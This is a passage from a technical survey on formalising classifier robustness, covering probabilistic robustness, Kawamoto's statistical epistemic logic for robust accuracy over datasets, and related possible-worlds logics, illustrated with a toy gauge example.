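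These distances are small. According to Cohen and colleagues, a change of size 1 could alter 100 pixels by 25 brightness levels out of 255, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The edit that replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple had a size more than six times the largest radius in the table. A change of size 3 or less will rarely alter the ground truth of a photograph, but people would also ignore many larger changes.

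### Rare failures and attackers

One can also apply the probabilistic clause to the original network alone. *PROVEN* (Weng and Chen, 2018) does this with the linear bounds that verifiers already compute. For the two-input network from the discussion of verifiers, the bound on the margin at (1, 1) with ε = 0.8 is x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 0.8. Its lowest value in the ball is −0.4, so it cannot certify □p on the fixed-distance reading. But it is positive on 23/24 of the ball, so under uniform noise the class stays p with a probability of at least 95.8%. On MNIST and CIFAR networks, *PROVEN* certified distances up to around 75% larger than the worst-case method CROWN did, with at least 99.99% confidence.

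There are good arguments for requiring only robustness to most perturbations. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that robustness to all perturbations of all inputs can very rarely be achieved, and that an average over inputs and perturbations is a natural measure for a whole network. In the running example, about 93% of random perturbations smaller than 1 leave the class unchanged, but only 59% of the inputs are robust to all of them. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes training for robustness to most perturbations and proves that, for some classes of problems, this sacrifices almost no accuracy and needs no more data than ordinary training, while robustness to every perturbation can require arbitrarily more data.

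The objection is that an attacker does not choose perturbations at random. At 8.45, "high" has a probability of 0.95 and easily passes the test, but adding 0.1 to the input changes the output to "low". Raising τ to 0.95 would make the classifier fail at this input, but it would pass again if the region classified as "low" were half as wide.

The gap is much wider in high dimensions. Suppose the decision boundary near a photograph with 150,528 values is a flat plane at distance 0.5, and the noise has σ = 0.1. A typical noise vector has size 39, or 78 times the distance to the boundary, but nearly all of it runs parallel to the plane. Only about one perturbation in 3.5 million crosses the plane, so the photograph counts as robust at any practical threshold. An attacker who knows the network can follow the gradient of the score across the plane. This agrees with Szegedy and colleagues' comparison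 of random and adversarial changes.

Which definition of robustness is appropriate therefore depends on where the perturbations come from. Dust on a lens and electrical noise in a sensor are not chosen to cause errors, so a failure rate of one in 3.5 million may be acceptable. The perturbations used to measure that rate must match those that occur in practice, since a rate measured under Gaussian noise may not hold for rain. An attacker who puts stickers on a road sign can search for the rare changes that cause errors, so a small failure probability offers little protection, and the guarantee must cover every change the attacker can make. *PRBench* (2025), the first benchmark for training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness, reports results under both random perturbations and four common attacks.

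Hornischer regards the probabilistic reading as a promising middle way between requiring p to hold within a fixed distance, which is too strict, and within some distance, which is too lenient. With uniform noise inside the ball, it is weaker than the fixed-distance reading, because p has probability 1 if it holds everywhere in the ball. With Gaussian noise in many dimensions, neither reading implies the other. Almost all the noise lands far outside a small ball, so p can hold throughout the ball and still be improbable. The choice of noise matters as much as the choice of norm did before, and changing either the noise or the threshold can change the truth value of □p.

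## Datasets as possible worlds: robust accuracy in statistical epistemic logic

A classifier is either right or wrong about a single input, but engineers usually judge it by its accuracy, such as the percentage of test images it gets right. A logic whose worlds are single inputs cannot express that percentage, so Kawamoto uses whole datasets as worlds. A robustness statement is then about how far accuracy can fall if an attacker may slightly change every input in the dataset.

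### Records, datasets and formulas

The framework is statistical epistemic logic, which Kawamoto first applied to hypothesis tests and data privacy in *Statistical Epistemic Logic*. Its models, called distributional Kripke models, have two levels, states and worlds. A state is one record, consisting of an input, its true label and the classifier's predicted label. A world is a dataset, which may contain the same record more than once. The probability of a property in a dataset is the share of records that have it.

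Formulas also come in two kinds. Statements about a record, written ψ here, combine atomic sentences with ¬ and ∧. For classifiers, the atomic sentences are the class statements p and the ground-truth statements p⁺. Statements about a dataset w, written φ, have these clauses:

- w ⊨ P_I ψ if and only if the share of records in w that satisfy ψ lies in I, a set of numbers between 0 and 1.
- w ⊨ ψ ⊃ φ if and only if some record in w satisfies ψ, and φ is true of the dataset that contains only the records with ψ.
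- w ⊨ K_a φ if and only if φ is true of every dataset accessible from w under the relation named a.

The connectives ¬ and ∧ work as usual. If I contains every number from 0.9 to 1, write P≥0.9 for P_I. The operator ⊃ expresses conditional probability, which is all that the common performance measures need:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | the share of inputs classified as p that truly are p | p ⊃ P_I p⁺ |
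| Recall | the share of true p-inputs that the classifier assigns to p | p⁺ ⊃ P_I p |
| Accuracy | the share of inputs on which p and p⁺ agree | P_I (p ↔ p⁺) |

This formula measures accuracy for one class at a time. For the digit 2, a 7 that the network classifies as a 9 counts as agreement, because neither label is 2. Overall accuracy for ten digits needs the longer formula P_I ((p₀ ∧ p₀⁺) ∨ … ∨ (p₉ ∧ p₉⁺)).

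Conditions can be nested, as in Kawamoto's example of a car's pedestrian detector that has to work in snow. If *crossing* means "the detector reports a pedestrian crossing the road", the formula *snowy* ⊃ (*crossing*⁺ ⊃ P≥0.9 *crossing*) requires a recall of at least 90% on photographs from snowy days. A program can check whether a finite dataset satisfies any formula that doesn't contain K in time proportional to the number of records.

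### Which datasets are close

To express robustness, Kawamoto makes w′ accessible from w if the ∞-Wasserstein distance between their inputs is at most ε. For two datasets of the same size, this distance is the largest gap between paired inputs when the inputs are paired one-to-one to make that gap as small as possible. (In general, a pairing may also split a record's probability between several inputs.) So w′ is accessible exactly when one can turn w into w′ by moving each input by at most ε. K_ε denotes the corresponding operator.

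Five readings from the running example are 6.5, 7.2, 7.4, 8.0 and 9.8. Kawamoto assumes finitely many possible inputs, so we assume the gauge displays two decimals. The ground truth and the classifier's output are both "high" for all five readings, so recall is 5/5. An attacker who can move each reading by up to 1 can change 6.5 to 5.5 and 8.0 to 8.55, and the classifier outputs "low" for both. The largest move is 1, so the new dataset is accessible for ε = 1. The attacker cannot get a "low" output from the other three readings, and all five stay truly high wherever the attacker moves them. Worst-case recall is therefore 3/5.

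| Distance ε | Worst-case recall |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 5/5 |
| from 0.5 to below 1.1 | 3/5 |
| from 1.1 to below 1.2 | 2/5 |
| 1.2 or more | 0/5 |

Other distances between datasets would describe different attackers. If only the average move had to be at most 1, the attacker could make all five readings "low", since the moves they need (0.5, 1.2, 1.1, 0.5 and 1.2) average 0.9. Total variation, another common distance between distributions, depends on how much probability differs, not on how far inputs have moved. Replacing one reading in five gives a distance of 0.2 however far away the replacement is, while shifting all five by 0.01 gives the maximum distance of 1. The 2019 version of Kawamoto's paper doesn't specify a distance in its definition but recommends ∞-Wasserstein for attacks limited by a norm.

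### Targeted and total robustness

Let δ be the error rate that an engineer is willing to accept, and let I contain the numbers from 1 − δ to 1. Kawamoto's two main formulas, for a true class p and a wrong class q, are:

- Targeted robustness: K_ε(p⁺ ⊃ P_I ¬q). However the attacker moves the inputs, at most a share δ of the true p-inputs get class q.
- Total robustness: K_ε(p⁺ ⊃ P_I p). However the attacker moves the inputs, at least a share 1 − δ of the true p-inputs get class p.

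The 2020 version calls the second property non-targeted robustness. The formula for total robustness is the formula for recall with K_ε in front. The five readings satisfy it for *high* with ε = 1 and δ = 0.4, but not for any smaller δ.

According to Kawamoto, total robustness implies targeted robustness, because an input that gets p does not get q. It also implies ordinary recall at the same threshold, because every dataset is accessible from itself. Kawamoto states the first implication for any I, but it needs an I that contains every number above its lowest one. If I = {0.6}, a classifier might give p to exactly 60% of the true p-inputs and q to none. The share without q would then be 100%, which is not in I.

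As on the probabilistic reading, targeted robustness against every wrong class does not guarantee total robustness with the same δ, because the error rates for the separate classes add up.

In words, Kawamoto defines these properties using the probability that a perturbed input gets the wrong class. For one fixed input and a deterministic classifier, that probability is either 0 or 1. A δ between 0 and 1 is meaningful in the formulas because they take the share over the whole dataset. The probabilistic reading instead takes the probability over random perturbations of one input.

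Putting K_ε in front of the other measures gives further kinds of robustness, which Kawamoto had not found formalised anywhere. For the pedestrian detector, robust recall protects people on the road, and robust precision protects the passengers, since a false alarm could make the car brake suddenly in front of other traffic. In the running example with ε = 1, the worst-case precision of "high" on the five readings is 3/3, but recall drops to 3/5.

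The order of operators matters when a defence processes the inputs. Kawamoto writes Δ_T φ for "φ is true after transformation T of the dataset" and models such a defence by putting Δ_T in front of the robustness formula, so T transforms the test data before the attacker alters it. If the attacker acts first, as with a sticker on a road sign, the right order is K_ε Δ_T(p⁺ ⊃ P_I p). Suppose T replaces any reading from 8.5 to 8.6 with 8.7. Applied before the attack, T changes none of the five readings, so worst-case recall remains 3/5. Applied after the attack, T restores the correct classification of the reading that the attacker moved into the pocket, so worst-case recall rises to 4/5.

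### Ground truth before and after the attack

Kawamoto's first attempt at targeted robustness was p⁺ ⊃ K_ε P_I ¬q, with I = {1}. This formula selects the inputs that truly belong to p before the attacker alters them. One objection is that a person may no longer recognise a panda in the altered photograph. The final version puts K_ε first, so it selects the inputs that truly belong to p after the attack.

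The two orders give the same result for the five readings, because none of these readings can leave its true class. The orders differ once the dataset includes a sixth reading, 4.5, which is low and which the classifier labels "low". With ε = 1, an attacker can move it to 5.3, where the ground truth is "high" but the output is still "low".

| Measure | Before the attack | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
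| accuracy, K₁ P_I (*high* ↔ *high*⁺) | 6/6 | 3/6 |
| recall of "high", K₁(*high*⁺ ⊃ P_I *high*) | 5/5 | 3/6 |
| recall of "high", *high*⁺ ⊃ K₁ P_I *high* | 5/5 | 3/5 |
| recall of "low", K₁(*low*⁺ ⊃ P_I *low*) | 1/1 | no "low" inputs left |
| recall of "low", *low*⁺ ⊃ K₁ P_I *low* | 1/1 | 1/1 |

Experiments on robust accuracy normally keep the original labels, which would give 4/6 here. Kawamoto's formula gives 3/6 because it also counts the error at 5.3. Under this formula, a perturbation that changes the true class counts as an error if the classifier doesn't predict the new class.

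The fourth row shows a flaw in the clause for ⊃. Once 4.5 moves to 5.3, the dataset contains no truly low reading, so *low*⁺ ⊃ φ is false whatever φ is. Total robustness for "low" then fails at every threshold, even though this classifier outputs "low" for every truly low input. Kawamoto elsewhere uses ψ ⊃ ⊥, where ⊥ is a contradiction, to express that no record satisfies ψ. That would be right if ψ ⊃ φ were true whenever no record satisfied ψ, but the clause makes it false. Changing the clause, or adding "or no record satisfies ψ" to the robustness formulas, would fix this.

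### What it costs to test

A formula with K_ε concerns every dataset within distance ε of the given one, and Kawamoto states that nobody can test it in practical time unless the model has few worlds. With two decimals and ε = 1, even the five readings allow nearly 200 billion datasets, because four of them can each take 201 values and 9.8 can take 121.

For plain shares, however, checking all the combinations is unnecessary. An attacker can move each record independently, so the worst dataset consists of the worst move for each record. More exactly, K_ε P≥τ ψ is true at w if and only if ψ holds at every input within ε for at least a share τ of the records:

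1. Call a record safe if ψ holds at every input within ε of it. Safe records still satisfy ψ after any permitted move, so the share with ψ never falls below the share of safe records.
2. The attacker can move every unsafe record to an input without ψ and leave the safe ones alone. The share with ψ is then exactly the share of safe records.

The five readings therefore need only 925 separate checks. For images, a verifier can settle each record with one query under the fixed-distance reading with "at most ε". Worst-case recall takes more care because records can enter or leave the true class, but one can still compute it record by record.

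The published figures for certified networks are statements of this kind. For example, Leino and colleagues certified 95.7% on MNIST at an L2 distance of 0.3. This implies that K_0.3 P≥0.957 *correct* is true of the test set for the underlying network, provided that no change of that size alters the true digit. This condition is the main difficulty because, as Kawamoto acknowledges, a sentence such as "this image shows a panda" has no mathematical definition.

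A dataset formula also does not identify which records fail. K cannot occur inside a statement about a record, so "8.0 is not robust" can be expressed only as a statement about a dataset containing just that record. At such a dataset, K_ε P≥1 p is equivalent to □p with "at most ε".

### In what sense K expresses knowledge

In the original logic, accessible worlds are those that an observer cannot tell apart. Kawamoto gives the example of a coin that is either fair or lands heads 40% of the time. The two possibilities are hard to distinguish after 50 flips and much easier after 500. The observer knows φ if φ is true in every world consistent with the evidence.

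A tester who evaluates robustness can see the test set but does not know which altered dataset an attacker will submit. K_ε φ means that φ holds for all the candidate datasets, so the tester can rely on φ without knowing which one it will be. The logic uses statistics for proportions within a dataset but assigns no probabilities to the datasets themselves, because nobody can reliably estimate what an attacker will do. It considers the worst case across datasets instead.

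The laws for K_ε reflect the properties of a distance. T, B and the triangle law K_ε₊ᵣφ → K_εK_ᵣφ all hold. Law 4, the epistemic principle that whoever knows something also knows that they know it, generally holds only for ε = 0. In the example of the five readings, a tester with ε = 0.4 knows that recall is 5/5, since the nearest failures are 0.5 away. But the attacker could change 6.5 to 6.2, and at that dataset the tester would no longer know that recall is 5/5, because 6.2 is within 0.4 of 5.9, a reading the classifier would miss.

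Kawamoto concludes that the operator expresses knowledge only for ε = 0 and is otherwise closer to belief. But for ε = 0 there is no perturbation, so on this view robustness would never be knowledge. "Belief" is not quite right either, because beliefs can be false and law T excludes that. The operator is closer to knowledge as Williamson treats it in his argument about feeling cold, where knowledge must survive small changes in the situation.

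Theorem 1 applies to datasets as well. Small steps can turn a dataset that the classifier gets entirely right into one that it gets entirely wrong. So "accuracy is at least 80%" cannot be robust at every dataset where it is true. Kawamoto's formulas avoid this conflict because they express robustness only for the test set.

### Sampling error and later work

A correct statement about the test set may not describe the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Kawamoto notes that performance formulas should in principle hold at an infinite dataset that represents the true distribution, and that a finite test set is only a substitute for it. K_ε covers altered inputs but not an unrepresentative sample. With five readings, a standard 95% confidence interval for a worst-case recall of 3/5 runs from about 15% to 95%. If truly high readings are spread evenly between 5 and 10, the actual worst-case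 recall for ε = 1 is 18%.

Belief Hoare logic addresses sampling error directly. Hoare logic is used to prove that if a precondition holds before a program runs, a postcondition holds afterwards. *Formalizing Statistical Beliefs in Hypothesis Testing Using Program Logic* (Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga) extends it to programs that carry out hypothesis tests. Statistically believing a hypothesis means knowing that either the hypothesis is true or the sample is unluckily far from the population. The later version, *Sound and Relatively Complete Belief Hoare Logic for Statistical Hypothesis Testing Programs* (Kawamoto, Sato and Suenaga, 2022), adds a third possibility, that the population does not meet the test's requirements.

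Their examples are drug trials, but comparisons of classifiers raise the same problems. Suppose an engineer wants to show that a new network's robust accuracy differs from that of at least one of two older networks, and the separate tests give p-values of 0.03 and 0.04. Because two tests give two chances of a false alarm, the logic adds the p-values, so the p-value for the combined claim may be as high as 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. A proof in this logic would cover the inference from the test results, but each network's robustness on its test images would still need its own certificate.

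Kubyshkina and Primiero (2024) use possible worlds differently in *A possible worlds semantics for trustworthy non-deterministic computations*. Each world in their empirical models is one run of a system. An output is trustworthy if its observed frequency differs from its expected probability by at most a threshold that depends on the number of runs. For example, if a simulated die shows 3 three times and 5 eight times in 18 throws, it is trustworthy for 3 but not for 5. One intended application is checking whether a credit-risk classifier's predictions for a protected group match a reference distribution.

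This notion of trustworthiness does not involve similar inputs, so it is independent of robustness. Suppose the maker of the gauge says that the classifier outputs "high" for 78% of readings between 5 and 10. Tests on evenly spread readings will confirm the figure, which makes the classifier trustworthy in this sense. An attacker who can move each reading by 1 can still reduce the share of "high" outputs to 18%.

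Kubyshkina and Primiero also define a knowledge operator, which requires trustworthiness to persist over any number of further runs. A die that shows each number once in six throws and only sixes afterwards is trustworthy on the first six throws but not known to be trustworthy. The inputs to a classifier in use may likewise change after testing, and a fixed series of past tests cannot rule this out.
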